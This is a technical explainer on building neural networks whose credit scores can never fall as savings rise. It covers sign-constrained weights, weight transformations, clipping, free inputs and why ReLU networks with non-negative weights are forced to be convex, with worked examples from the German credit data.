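# Monotonic neural networks as fairness rules: guaranteeing that higher savings never lower a score

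## What the rule says and how an ordinary network breaks it

A monotonicity constraint means that when one input to a predictive model rises and every other input stays fixed, the output can move in only one direction. Suppose two people apply to a bank for the same loan, with the same income, years in their jobs and record of paying bills. One has €5,000 in savings and the other has €8,000, but the bank's model gives the lower score to the one with €8,000. A constraint that stops the score from falling as savings rise makes this impossible for any two applicants who differ only in savings.

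Lenders already work under rules of this kind. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes how, in regulated risk scoring, raising a borrower's exposure, such as their card balance or how far behind they are on payments, must never lower the risk score. Supervisors want risk models that are conceptually sound and can be explained and challenged, and making the score respond to exposure in only one direction is a standard way to satisfy them. The direction depends on what the output measures, so extra savings must never lower a credit score or raise a predicted probability of default.

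### The rule as an inequality

Write f for the model's output, z for the input in question (here savings) and x for all the other inputs together. In the form that Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, use, f is monotone non-decreasing in z if

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0.

Reversing the inequality makes f monotone non-increasing in z. The term is "non-decreasing" rather than "increasing" because ≥ allows the output to stay flat, so a model that ignores savings still obeys the savings rule. Ensuring that savings count requires the strict version, with > in place of ≥.

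If f is smooth, there is an equivalent condition on its slope:

∂f/∂z ≥ 0 for every x and every z.

The partial derivative ∂f/∂z is the rate at which the output changes when only z changes. Many networks have kinks, where this derivative does not exist, and the inequality still defines the rule at those points.

The rule is demanding because it covers every combination of inputs, including those no past applicant had. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues define a breach as a counterexample pair, meaning two cases that differ in only one input, where the case with the higher value gets the lower output. One such pair proves that a model is not monotone, but checking a million pairs without finding one does not prove that it is. A function is jointly monotone in several inputs exactly when none of them has a counterexample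 pair. If a model is monotone in both savings and job tenure, an applicant with more of both therefore cannot score lower than an otherwise identical applicant, because raising savings first and then tenure does not lower the score at either step.

The rule applies only when "all else" is equal. If the applicant with €8,000 in savings wants 48 months to repay and the one with €5,000 wants 12, the rule doesn't determine which of them should score higher. It also doesn't imply that savers score higher on average, since they may tend to ask for larger loans. "All else" means all the model's other inputs, so two applicants can count as equal and still differ in ways that nobody recorded.

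Most models need the rule for only some inputs, which is called partial monotonicity. Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, divide the inputs into those where some values are plainly better than others and those where they would rather not judge. Their model of reoffending, for example, applies the rule to prior convictions but not to age. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, similarly leaves a credit input unconstrained when the evidence on its direction is mixed. Koklev also checks that the numerical codes of each input follow the order of its economic meaning. This matters because a rule that "more never hurts" makes no sense if code 4 stands for "unknown".

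### The network

A feedforward network is a chain of simple calculations that runs from the inputs to an output without loops. Its basic part is the unit. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, the activation function σ:

h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Without activation functions, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum, which can only represent straight-line relationships.

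Three activation functions matter here. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, y), which is zero for negative sums y and leaves positive sums unchanged. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has a similar shape and runs from −1 to 1. None of the three falls as y rises, so if a network's output falls when savings rise, the weights are the cause.

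For a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, the last layer produces a single number that can take any value, the log-odds, and a sigmoid turns it into a probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 2 to about 88%. Because the sigmoid always rises, the rule holds for the probability if and only if it holds for the log-odds.

Two ReLU units suffice to break the savings rule. Let s be savings in thousands of euros, keep every other input fixed, and let the log-odds of repayment be

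0.4 · ReLU(s) − 0.6 · ReLU(s − 5).

Up to €5,000 in savings, the second unit outputs zero, and each extra thousand adds 0.4 to the log-odds. Above €5,000, the second unit subtracts 0.6 per thousand, so each extra thousand lowers the log-odds by 0.2. The applicant with €5,000 gets log-odds of 2.0, or a predicted 88% chance of repaying, and the applicant with €8,000 gets 1.4, or 80%.

Such weights come from training, which starts with random values and compares the network's predictions with what past borrowers did. A loss function combines the errors into one number. The accuracy part of Cole and Williamson's loss is cross-entropy, which is −log p for a borrower who repaid and −log(1 − p) for one who did not, where p is the predicted probability of repayment. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with each weight, usually by backpropagation, then moves every weight a small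 step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The loss depends only on the predictions for borrowers in the training data, and no term in it compares a borrower with a hypothetical one who differs only in having more savings.

### Seven rules for German borrowers

Cole and Williamson wrote a full set of such rules for *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a dataset from the UCI Machine Learning Repository that fairness researchers often use. It describes 1,000 borrowers by 20 inputs and labels each borrower a good or bad credit risk. Most of the inputs are categories. Savings, for instance, are recorded as under 100 Deutsche Mark, 100 to 500, 500 to 1,000, 1,000 or more, or "unknown/no savings account". Cole and Williamson turned seven inputs into ordered numbers and gave each a direction.

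| Input | Effect on the score | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Current account balance | may only help | no penalty for more money in reserve |
| Savings balance | may only help | no penalty for more money in reserve |
| Employment tenure | may only help | no penalty for more stable employment |
| Credit history | may only help | no penalty for a better history |
| Loan amount | may only hurt | no reward for borrowing more |
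| Loan length in months | may only hurt | no reward for wanting more months to repay |
| Instalments as a share of disposable income | may only hurt | none of its own |

The paper calls the last input "investment as income percentage", but its name in the dataset is the instalment rate. All seven directions hold "all other things constant", and Cole and Williamson say they chose them "intuitively". They did not first test the directions against the data or ask lenders about them.

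Intuition seems a fair guide for savings and credit history, but less clearly so for employment tenure. Earlier in the same paper, Cole and Williamson say they would not want to impose a value judgement on years in one's current position, which is closely related to tenure with an employer.

The three rules about the loan itself also interact. If the amount stays fixed and the loan gets longer, each monthly instalment shrinks. For the smaller instalment to be the same share of the borrower's disposable income, that income must be smaller too. Income is not a separate input in this dataset, so the rule on loan length, with the other inputs held fixed, in effect compares a borrower with a slightly poorer one. The rule may still be right, but the reason for it is then partly the lower income and not only the longer repayment.

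### Why training does not supply the rules

One might hope that a network would pick up such obvious regularities from the records. Wang and Gupta describe four ways in which it can fail to, and savings can illustrate each of them:

- Sparse regions: if only three past borrowers had more than €50,000 and one of them defaulted, the network may treat large savings as a warning sign.
- Noise: if borrowers with €8,000 happened to have a bad year, a flexible network will bend its curve to fit their bad luck.
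- Biased labels: if loan officers used to mark older people down as poor risks, and older people had more savings, the network will learn to count savings against an applicant.
- Inputs left out of the model: if many large balances came from private loans by relatives, and the file has no entry for such debts, savings will stand in for the debt.

More data would help with the first two but not the last two, because there the recorded outcomes really do get worse as savings rise, and an unconstrained network that fits them is minimizing its loss as intended. Developers can also cause the problem themselves. Cole and Williamson show that a penalty for unequal average scores between groups can make a curve slope downward.

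The German records contain a small case of their own. Universität Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, a description of the same loans, gives the share of good and bad loans in each savings band. (Its coding comes from the Munich archive behind the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), which corrects coding errors in the older file.) Converted into people, the shares look like this:

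| Savings | Borrowers | Repaid as agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown or no savings account | 603 | 64.0% |
| Under 100 DM | 103 | 67.0% |
| 100 to 500 DM | 63 | 82.5% |
| 500 to 1,000 DM | 48 | 87.5% |
| 1,000 DM or more | 183 | 82.5% |

The percentages rise with savings until the top band, where they drop by five points. That drop depends on very few people. If three more of the 48 borrowers in the second-highest band had defaulted, the top two bands would have been in the expected order. (The bank oversampled bad loans, so the percentages are not real repayment rates.) But cross-entropy makes no allowance for small samples. A network given only the savings band would reach its lowest possible training loss by predicting exactly these percentages, and it would give people a lower score for having more than 1,000 DM in savings.

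A network that uses all the inputs has more ways to break the rule by accident. Cole and Williamson's networks had four hidden layers of ten units each and took 58 attributes, presumably because each category became its own column. Each network therefore had roughly 900 weights and biases, fitted to the 640 borrowers left after the test and validation cases were set aside. Most combinations of attributes appear in the data once or never.

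Larger datasets can also have too few examples of some cases. Wang and Gupta used records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card holders to predict default from marital status and how many months behind on payments a person was. Their model, a sum of one curve per input, was much simpler than a deep network, but it still predicted a lower risk for people five to six months overdue than for people two to three months overdue. Only 122 of about 21,000 training cases were three or more months behind, and the model had fitted their erratic averages. Wang and Gupta found the same kind of fault in a neural network that gives some law school applicants lower scores for having higher grades.

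Sivaraman and colleagues measured how common such reversals are. On four standard datasets, they searched for the best ordinary ReLU network, then used a solver to check whether changing only the inputs under a rule could move the prediction for each data point the wrong way. In a dataset on cars, where a heavier car should never get a better predicted fuel economy, up to half of the points had a counterexample. The highest share in any of the datasets was 98%. The counts include reversals of any size, and the solver could search an input's whole permitted range, including values far from any real car, so the figures do not measure how much harm the reversals would do. They are strong evidence that good ordinary training does not produce a monotone network by default. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) point out in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that it may not do so even when the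 true relation is monotone and as simple as a cubic curve.

Checking a model's accuracy does not reveal the fault either. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, trained neural additive models, which give each input its own small network and add up the results, so that anyone can plot the effect of each input. On records of defendants in Florida, the model's estimate of the risk of reoffending rose by 0.41 on the log-odds scale for one past felony, by 0.40 for two and by 0.37 for three. In a second model, trained on records of 299 heart failure patients, high blood pressure and diabetes raised the estimated chance of survival. That model misclassified 18.9% of patients and an ordinary fully connected network misclassified 20.3%, so anyone comparing only error rates would have chosen the additive model despite its fault.

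## Fixing the signs of weights

The two-unit example network broke the savings rule because of one negative weight, the −0.6 on its second unit. If every weight had been zero or more, extra savings could only have raised the score or left it unchanged. The oldest way to make a network monotone is to rule out such weights from the start. A sign constraint requires a weight to be non-negative or non-positive, and training then sets only its size.

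Runje and Shankaranarayana trace the technique to *Application of the Back Propagation Neural Network Algorithm with Monotonicity Constraints* (Archer and Wang, 1993). Archer and Wang wanted to sort cases into two groups, as a lender sorts good risks from bad, and had noticed that the boundary between the groups often behaved unpredictably while a network trained on statistical data. In *Monotonic Networks* (1998), Sill predicted corporate bond ratings with a network that combines weighted sums by taking maxima and minima. To fix the signs, Sill passed each raw weight, the unconstrained number that training adjusts, through an exponential function. Most later versions also keep the raw weight separate from the constrained weight computed from it.

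### Why the order survives every layer

Suppose first that every weight in the network is non-negative and that the activation function σ never falls. Take two applicants, Anna and Ben, who differ only in that Ben has more savings. A unit in the first layer computes

w₁ · savings + (terms for the other inputs) + b.

The other terms and the bias b are the same for both applicants. Since w₁ ≥ 0, Ben's sum is at least as large as Anna's, and since σ never decreases, the unit's output for Ben is also at least as large as for Anna. This holds for every unit in the layer, although the difference may be large in one unit and zero in another.

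A unit in the second layer computes v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + c, where the h's are the outputs of the first layer. Each h is at least as large for Ben as for Anna, and no v is negative, so each term, and therefore the sum, is at least as large for Ben. σ again preserves the order. The same argument applies to every later layer, up to the log-odds.

*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (Bahmani, 2026) gives this proof by induction for networks that model how soft tissue responds to stretching. The proof uses no derivatives, so it also covers ReLU, which is not differentiable at zero. It uses no data either, so the guarantee covers every combination of inputs, both before and after training. Biases cancel in the comparison, so they need no constraint.

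A second proof, by the chain rule, shows where a reversal comes from when there is one. With one hidden layer, the slope of the output f with respect to savings s is

∂f/∂s = v₁ · σ′(y₁) · w₁ + v₂ · σ′(y₂) · w₂ + …

Here yⱼ is the weighted sum inside unit j, σ′ is the slope of the activation function, wⱼ is the unit's weight on savings and vⱼ is its output weight. Each term corresponds to one path from savings to the output. In a deeper network the paths are longer, and each contributes the product of all the weights and slopes along it. Cole and Williamson's networks, with four hidden layers of ten units, have 10,000 paths from each input to the output. Because σ′ is never negative, a path can lower the output as savings rise only if it contains an odd number of negative weights, so no path can lower it if the network has no negative weights.

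The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The network 2 · tanh(s) − tanh(s) rises with s even though one of its weights is −1. *Deep Learning for Stable Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Gao and Pajic, 2020) gives another example, in which a negative weight feeds a unit whose output never changes. Two negative weights on the same path also cancel, which some newer designs exploit. Sign constraints thus exclude all non-monotone networks, but also some monotone ones. Depending on the activation function, they may also exclude some monotone functions, so that no permitted network can approximate them closely.

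### Inputs that help, inputs that hurt and free inputs

A credit model needs savings to push the score up, the loan amount to push it down, and perhaps age to do either. Write w for a raw weight and τ for a weight transformation, meaning a function that turns any number into a positive one (or, for some choices, into zero). Cole and Williamson then assign the weights as follows:

| Input | Weights in the first layer | Weights in all later layers |
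|---|---|---|
| May only help | τ(w) | τ(w) |
| May only hurt | −τ(w) | τ(w) |
| Free | w | τ(w) |

For an input that can only lower the score, the proof is the same with the order reversed. A larger loan lowers every first-layer sum or leaves it unchanged, and because the weights in the later layers are all positive, the score also falls or stays the same. Feeding the network the negative of the loan amount and giving it positive weights has the same effect.

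The later weights must be positive even when most inputs are free, because each hidden unit adds savings, amount and age into a single sum. A negative weight after that unit would reverse its response to all three.

The requirement applies only to units that a constrained input can reach. Runje and Shankaranarayana describe a variant in which the free inputs first pass through a separate network of any kind, whose outputs later join the constrained inputs. Savings do not pass through that network, so its weights can have any sign.

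Runje and Shankaranarayana also write the whole rule compactly, with the absolute value as τ. An indicator vector t has one entry per input: 1 if the output must not fall as the input rises, −1 if it must not rise, and 0 if the input is free. The operation |W|ₜ replaces each weight w in the matrix W by |w|, −|w| or w when the entry for the input it multiplies is 1, −1 or 0, respectively. The first layer uses t, and every later layer uses a vector of 1s.

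For the German credit data, t has four entries of 1, three of −1 and 51 of 0. In Cole and Williamson's network, this fixes the signs of 70 of the 580 weights in the first layer and all 310 weights in the later layers.

To make ordered categories fit the rule, one can number them or replace them with a series of yes-or-no inputs. For savings, these would be "at least 100 DM", "at least 500 DM" and "at least 1,000 DM", so a borrower with 700 DM has the values 1, 1 and 0. Each input has its own positive weights, so moving up a band can never lower the score, but the network can still learn that one step matters much more than another.

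Inputs computed from savings can also break the guarantee. Suppose the file includes the loan amount as a share of savings, and the network uses this ratio without a sign constraint. Extra savings reduce the ratio, which can lower the score despite the constraint on savings itself. The ratio therefore needs its own constraint, so that a higher ratio can never raise the score.

### A small network in numbers

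Take a network with two tanh units, no biases and three inputs: savings, amount and age, each on a scale where 0 is typical and 1 is high. Savings may only help, the amount may only hurt and age is free. For τ, use the offset exponential linear unit that Cole and Williamson chose:

τ(w) = w if w > 1, and τ(w) = e^(w−1) if w ≤ 1.

| | Savings | Amount | Age | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, raw | −0.5 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 1.5 |
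| Unit 1, transformed | 0.223 | −0.819 | −1.2 | 1.5 |
| Unit 2, raw | 2 | 0 | 0.7 | −1 |
| Unit 2, transformed | 2 | −0.368 | 0.7 | 0.135 |

With all three inputs at 0, the output is 0 for both sets of weights. Now raise savings to 1. The raw network gives

1.5 · tanh(−0.5) − 1 · tanh(2) = −0.693 − 0.964 ≈ −1.66.

Both paths contain one negative weight, so both lower the score of the applicant with more savings. The transformed network gives

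1.5 · tanh(0.223) + 0.135 · tanh(2) = 0.329 + 0.130 ≈ +0.46.

Next, keep savings at 1 and raise the amount to 1. The transformed output becomes

1.5 · tanh(0.223 − 0.819) + 0.135 · tanh(2 − 0.368) = −0.801 + 0.125 ≈ −0.68.

The larger loan lowers the score by about 1.14. In the raw network, the same change raises the score from −1.66 to −0.53.

A single negative weight in a later layer can make the output fall when savings rise. Suppose we transform every weight in the example except the output weight of unit 2, which stays at −1. Raising savings from 0 to 1 then changes the output by 0.329 − 0.964, or about −0.63, even though every first-layer weight on savings is positive.

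Age keeps its raw weights, so the output can both rise and fall as age increases. With savings and amount at 0, the transformed output falls until age reaches about 3 and then rises by roughly 0.002. This reversal is tiny, but the constraint would not allow one of any size for savings.

Developers build the transformation τ into the network before training, because applying it to the weights of an ordinary network that has already been trained would change the output for almost every applicant and ruin the predictions. During training, the network makes every prediction with the transformed weights, while gradient descent adjusts the raw weights. A raw weight of −0.5 on savings does not mean that savings count against anyone, because the network uses the transformed weight, 0.223.

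### Choosing the transformation

Gradient descent moves each number up or down without regard to limits, and raw weights let it carry on doing so. The transformation adds one factor to the gradient of the loss L:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂τ(w) · τ′(w).

The slope τ′ comes in twice. It scales the step in the raw weight, and it scales the change in the transformed weight that results from that step. With plain gradient descent and small steps, a transformed weight therefore moves τ′(w)² times as fast as an unconstrained weight would. Working this out for a small weight and a large one shows how much the common choices differ:

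| Transformation | τ(w) | Can it be exactly 0? | Relative speed at a weight of 0.01 | Relative speed at a weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | \|w\| | yes, at w = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Square | w² | yes, at w = 0 | 0.04 | 40 |
| Exponential | e^w | no | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Softplus | log(1 + e^w) | no | 0.0001 | about 1 |
| Offset exponential linear unit | w above 1, e^(w−1) otherwise | no | 0.0001 | 1 |

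*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) names the absolute value and the square as the typical choices for fixing the signs of weights. The absolute value doesn't shrink the updates as a weight approaches zero. If a step carries the raw weight past zero, the transformed weight starts to grow again, so a weight that should be zero jitters near it. The absolute value has no slope at exactly zero, so the programmer has to pick one. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) uses +1, because with a slope of 0 a weight that reached zero would never move again.

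The square, which Bahmani uses, has that problem because its slope is 2w. A raw weight w of zero gets a gradient of zero, however much increasing it would reduce the loss. Few weights land exactly on zero, but those near it grow slowly.

The other three transformations never reach zero. If every weight is strictly positive and the activation function always rises, as tanh does, the output strictly rises with savings, whereas the basic rule allows savings to have no effect. The increase can still be too small to matter. A weight that has shrunk to 0.01 also grows back at about one ten-thousandth of the normal speed, so if training wrongly shrinks an input's weights early on, the error may take a long time to correct.

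Large weights are where the plain exponential does badly. A step that would change an ordinary weight by 0.01 changes an exponential weight of 10 by about 1, which makes training unstable. The offset exponential linear unit behaves like the exponential below 1 and leaves the raw weight as it is above 1. Both pieces have value 1 and slope 1 where they meet, so the join is smooth. Softplus does much the same without a join. (Adam, the optimiser that most of these researchers use, rescales the steps for each raw weight separately, which reduces the differences in speed but does not remove them.)

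Cole and Williamson compared four of the five transformations, leaving out the plain exponential. They trained networks on several test functions from many random starting points and recorded how often training converged, apparently counting a run as a failure if the network predicted the average for every case. The choice of transformation affected the success rate, and the effect varied with the test function. The choice mattered even when the first layer was free, because the later layers still used τ. They adopted the offset exponential linear unit because it was best or nearly best throughout. The test functions were simple curves, so the comparison is only weak evidence about which transformation works best for credit data, but it is a reason to try more than one.

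A developer has to choose the starting weights carefully, whichever transformation is used. Ordinary networks start with random weights on both sides of zero, whose contributions to a unit's sum largely cancel. Positive weights can't cancel this way, so a unit with n inputs has an expected sum of n times the average weight times the average input, and this shift away from zero can build up from layer to layer. Sartor and colleagues point out that in a sigmoid network the second layer multiplies positive outputs by positive weights, so its sums easily become large enough to push the units onto the flat part of the curve, where they hardly learn.

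Fingerhut and colleagues avoid this by scaling the initial weights so that they average 1.4/n. When they used 5 instead of 1.4, their network failed to fit even a simple curve with one input.

### Clipping

A developer can also fix the signs without τ. Wang and colleagues, who model systems such as populations of cooperating species, let gradient descent change the weights directly. After each step, they reset any negative weight to zero or to a random number close to zero. For inputs that may only lower the score, a developer would reset positive weights instead.

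Clipping has some advantages. Positive weights train at normal speed. A weight can be exactly zero without jitter, and it grows again as soon as a gradient update would increase it. Clipping gives as strong a guarantee as a transformation does, provided that it is the last step before anyone uses the network.

Fingerhut and colleagues tried clipping, which resets negative weights to zero, and rejected it. They trained on a wavy curve with one input, using only non-negative weights inside each of two subnetworks, and clipped the weights every 30 passes through the data. After 120 passes, 32.3% of the weights were exactly zero. The network accounted for 76% of the variation in the curve (R² = 0.76), compared with 98% when they used the absolute value instead.

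This preliminary test used one function and a harsh version of clipping. The network trained for 30 passes between clippings, so it could come to depend on negative weights and then lose them all at once. Clipping after every step, as Wang and colleagues describe, prevents this, so the result is only weak evidence about their method.

Wang and colleagues' own networks broke the rule for a different reason. They added batch normalization because they were concerned that hard constraints would lead training to poor solutions. Batch normalization standardizes the values passing through a layer and then multiplies them by a trained factor. Nothing kept that factor positive, and a negative factor reverses the order just as a negative weight does. Wang and colleagues accepted this as a way to soften the constraint, and their networks were monotone at most, but not all, of the points they tested.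 Sartor and colleagues note that forcing the factor to be non-negative, for example with softplus, would make the operation monotone again. A lender that has to promise that savings never count against an applicant needs this non-negative factor, because the proof requires every operation between savings and the score to preserve order, not only the multiplication by weights.

### Why free inputs lose nothing

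With every later weight positive, one might expect some restriction to spill over to free inputs such as age. Perhaps middle-aged borrowers repay most reliably and the score should rise with age and then fall. Positive output weights do not prevent this. The network

tanh(x + 1) + tanh(1 − x)

has two output weights of 1, and it rises to about 1.52 at x = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. The bend comes from the first layer, where one unit has a weight of 1 on x and the other a weight of −1.

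Cole and Williamson give a general argument that an unconstrained input is equivalent to a pair of constrained ones. The network receives the same input x twice, and its output must be non-decreasing in the first copy and non-increasing in the second. A first-layer unit then adds a positive multiple of x and a negative multiple of x, which together make a single weight on x of any sign. The network computes F(x, −x), where F is non-decreasing in both arguments.

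Requiring F to be non-decreasing in both inputs does not limit F(x, −x). The requirement restricts how the scores of two points are ordered only when one point is at least as high as the other in both coordinates. Ages 30 and 40 become the points (30, −30) and (40, −40). The second is higher in the first coordinate and lower in the second, so either age can get the higher score. The same is true of any two different ages.

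One can also write down a suitable F. Let g be the curve one wants for age, with as many bends as one likes, and let L be a number that its slope never exceeds in either direction. Define

F(u, v) = g((u − v)/2) + L · (u + v)/2.

The slope of F is (L + g′)/2 in u and (L − g′)/2 in v. Neither slope is negative, because g′ lies between −L and L. Setting u = x and v = −x makes the second term zero, so F equals g(x). Every such curve is therefore a slice through a function that is non-decreasing in both u and v.

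Monotonicity itself therefore does not restrict free inputs. But the network can only benefit from this if it can approximate F closely, which again depends on the activation function. For example, with ReLU and positive later weights, the output can only curve upwards, in both free and constrained inputs.

Cole and Williamson tested the idea on 1,000 points from a function that follows a sine wave in one input and never falls as the other rises. A network with the first input free and the second constrained recovered both shapes with reasonable precision. They then used the sum of two squares, which falls and then rises in each input, and kept the constraint on the second input even though it no longer matched the function. The network still followed the curve in the free input and found the best fit that never falls in the constrained one.

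Fingerhut and colleagues get the same freedom by changing the sign at the output instead. They train two networks that are both non-decreasing in every input and subtract one from the other. On a curve with six turning points, this difference reached an average R² of 0.986 to 0.996, depending on the number of layers, compared with 0.984 to 1.000 for ordinary networks of about the same size.

Their purpose is to verify networks in safety-critical systems, where engineers need to know how far the output can move when the inputs vary within given limits. Finding tight bounds on an ordinary network's output takes a lot of computation. A non-decreasing network has its lowest output where all inputs are lowest and its highest where all are highest, so evaluating both networks at these two points is enough to bound their difference. For networks with eight layers, this was 20,600 times as fast as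 α-CROWN, a leading method for ordinary networks, and gave a range only 5.1% wider.

For a single monotone credit score, the same two evaluations give the exact limits. If a lender knows only that an applicant has between €5,000 and €8,000 in savings, the scores at those two amounts are the applicant's lowest and highest possible scores.

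## Why ReLU fails here and bounded activations work

Making the weights positive ensures that the score never falls when savings rise. But if the activation function is ReLU, it also means that the network's output can only run straight or curve upwards, never downwards, however many layers and units the network has. This rules out many relationships that a lender would expect to find.

### Why the output can only curve upwards

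A function f is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For any two applicants a and b and any share t between 0 and 1,

f(ta + (1 − t)b) ≤ t · f(a) + (1 − t) · f(b).

The left side is the score of a blended applicant, who takes a share t of every input from a and the rest from b. The right side is the same blend of a's and b's scores. ReLU is convex because it is flat up to zero and then rises in a straight line. Softplus is also convex, as is the usual form of the exponential linear unit (ELU), which maps a sum y to y when it is positive and to e^y − 1 when it is negative.

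A network inherits this property if its activation functions are convex and never fall and all its weights after the first layer are non-negative, as Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, prove. The proof goes layer by layer. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs. This is a straight-line function, for which the two sides of the inequality are equal, whatever the signs of the weights. Now take any unit whose sum g is convex. Its output satisfies

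σ(g(ta + (1 − t)b)) ≤ σ(t · g(a) + (1 − t) · g(b)) ≤ t · σ(g(a)) + (1 − t) · σ(g(b)).

The first step holds because g is convex and σ never decreases, and the second because σ is convex. The unit's output is therefore convex. The next layer adds these outputs with non-negative weights, which preserves the inequality, so its sums are also convex. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the log-odds.

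This result does not depend on the signs of the first-layer weights, so it also covers free inputs. If age is left free, the score can fall and then rise with age, but not rise and then fall. If middle-aged borrowers repay most reliably and the true curve is a symmetrical hill, the closest convex curve is a flat line, and age would have no effect on the score. A ReLU network also could not have recovered the sine wave in Cole and Williamson's test of free inputs.

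Amos and colleagues wanted convexity because it makes it easy to find the inputs that give the lowest output. A lender computing a credit score doesn't need to find those inputs.

### What this means for savings

The slope of a convex curve never falls, so if the log-odds of repayment are convex in savings, each further euro must raise them by at least as much as the one before. Going from €50,000 to €51,000 must raise the log-odds by at least as much as going from nothing to €1,000. One would expect the opposite, since the first thousand can cover a missed pay cheque and the fifty-first changes little. A ReLU network with positive weights cannot learn such diminishing returns, even when they are clear in the data.

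The German loans give a rough idea of how much requiring convexity worsens the fit. The third and fourth columns below show the repayment rates with the lowest cross-entropy for the four savings bands with a known balance, numbered 1 to 4. The third column allows any rates that never fall from one band to the next. The fourth also requires the log-odds to be convex in the band number.

| Savings | Repaid as agreed | Best non-decreasing fit | Best fit that is also convex |
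|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 DM | 67.0% | 67.0% | 70.7% |
| 100 to 500 DM | 82.5% | 82.5% | 76.0% |
| 500 to 1,000 DM | 87.5% | 83.5% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 DM or more | 82.5% | 83.5% | 84.5% |

The monotonicity rule merges the top two bands and leaves the others unchanged. Convexity forces the log-odds onto a straight line, which overrates the people with the least savings by almost four percentage points and underrates the next two groups by about seven. Most of the misfit therefore comes from convexity, which the monotonicity rule doesn't require.

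Non-negative weights have another side effect besides convexity. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck et al., 2025) proves that in a ReLU network with only non-negative weights, the slope in one input never falls when another input rises. With one hidden layer, the chain rule gives the slope in savings as a sum of terms vⱼ · σ′(yⱼ) · wⱼ. A longer job tenure never lowers any yⱼ, and σ′ never falls as y rises because σ is convex, so no term shrinks. Savings must therefore count at least as much for someone with a long job tenure as for someone with a short one. For an input that can only lower the score, such as loan size, the direction flips, so savings cannot count for more on a large loan than on a small one. A lender would probably expect the reverse in both cases.

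As a result, ReLU networks with non-negative weights cannot approximate even some functions that are both monotone and convex. Suppose a lender bases the score on the larger of two balances, the applicant's and a guarantor's, which is max(x₁, x₂). When the guarantor has more, the applicant's balance no longer affects the score, so the slope with respect to that balance drops from 1 to 0 as the guarantor's balance rises past it. Bakaev and colleagues show that every such network has an average error on the unit square above some fixed positive number when approximating this function.

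In such a network, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 must add at least as much when x₂ = 1 as when x₂ = 0. For the maximum, it adds 0 when x₂ = 1 and 1 when x₂ = 0. The sizes of the network's errors at the four corners of the square must therefore total at least 1, so at least one error is 1/4 or more.

### Two curves that ReLU networks miss

The square root is a standard example of diminishing returns. In *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, Mikulincer and Reichman (2024) use it to show that ReLU networks with non-negative weights cannot approximate every monotone function. On the interval from 0 to 1, every such network differs from √x by at least 1/8 at some point.

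To see where the number comes from, suppose that a convex function N stays within c of √x everywhere. Then N(0) ≤ c and N(1) ≤ 1 + c. The point 1/4 is a blend of three parts 0 and one part 1, so convexity gives

N(1/4) ≤ ¾ · c + ¼ · (1 + c) = c + 1/4.

But √(1/4) is 1/2, so N(1/4) must be at least 1/2 − c. Both bounds can hold only if c ≥ 1/8. No convex function can therefore have a maximum error below 1/8, and the straight line x + 1/8 achieves exactly that. If x is savings in units of €10,000, the line overrates applicants with nothing or with €10,000 and underrates an applicant with €2,500, each by 1/8. The bound does not depend on the size of the network, so adding units cannot help.

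Runje and Shankaranarayana show the same failure with x³ between −1 and 1, which always rises but curves downwards on the left half and upwards on the right. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 2 or 32 ReLU units. Without constraints, the larger network could fit both halves. With non-negative weights, increasing the number of units from 2 to 32 did not significantly improve the fit, because networks with this constraint cannot curve downwards as the left half does. A calculation like the one for √x, using the points −1, −1/2 and 1/2, shows that every convex function differs from x³ by at least 1/4 somewhere on this interval.

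### Why the final sigmoid does not help

The final sigmoid gets flatter as the probability rises above 50%, so a plot of the probability against savings can look like diminishing returns. If every €1,000 adds 0.5 to the log-odds, an extra €1,000 lifts one applicant from 50% to 62% and another from 88% to 92%. This flattening happens only because the probability is approaching 100%. Once convex log-odds have started to rise, they keep rising at least as fast, so the probability cannot level off at 83%, as it does in the best non-decreasing fit to the German data.

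The sigmoid also doesn't change who gets a loan. It preserves order, so a cut-off on the probability is equivalent to a cut-off on the log-odds. For a convex function, the cases that score below a cut-off form a convex set, so any blend of two such cases also scores below the cut-off.

If the network scores repayment, the rejected applicants form the convex set. Suppose the lender rejects one person with large savings and a new job, and another with no savings and a long tenure. It must then reject anyone halfway between them in every input, so the network cannot reward a balance of moderate strengths. If age is a free input and everything else is equal, the network could reject only the middle-aged, but it could not approve them while rejecting younger and older applicants.

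If the same network predicts the log-odds of default instead, the lender approves applicants who score below the cut-off, so the approved applicants form a convex set. Any applicant halfway between two approved applicants is therefore also approved. The lender can approve only the middle-aged, but cannot reject only them. Each additional euro of savings lowers the log-odds of default by no more than the previous one, so the network can learn constant or diminishing returns to savings but not increasing ones.

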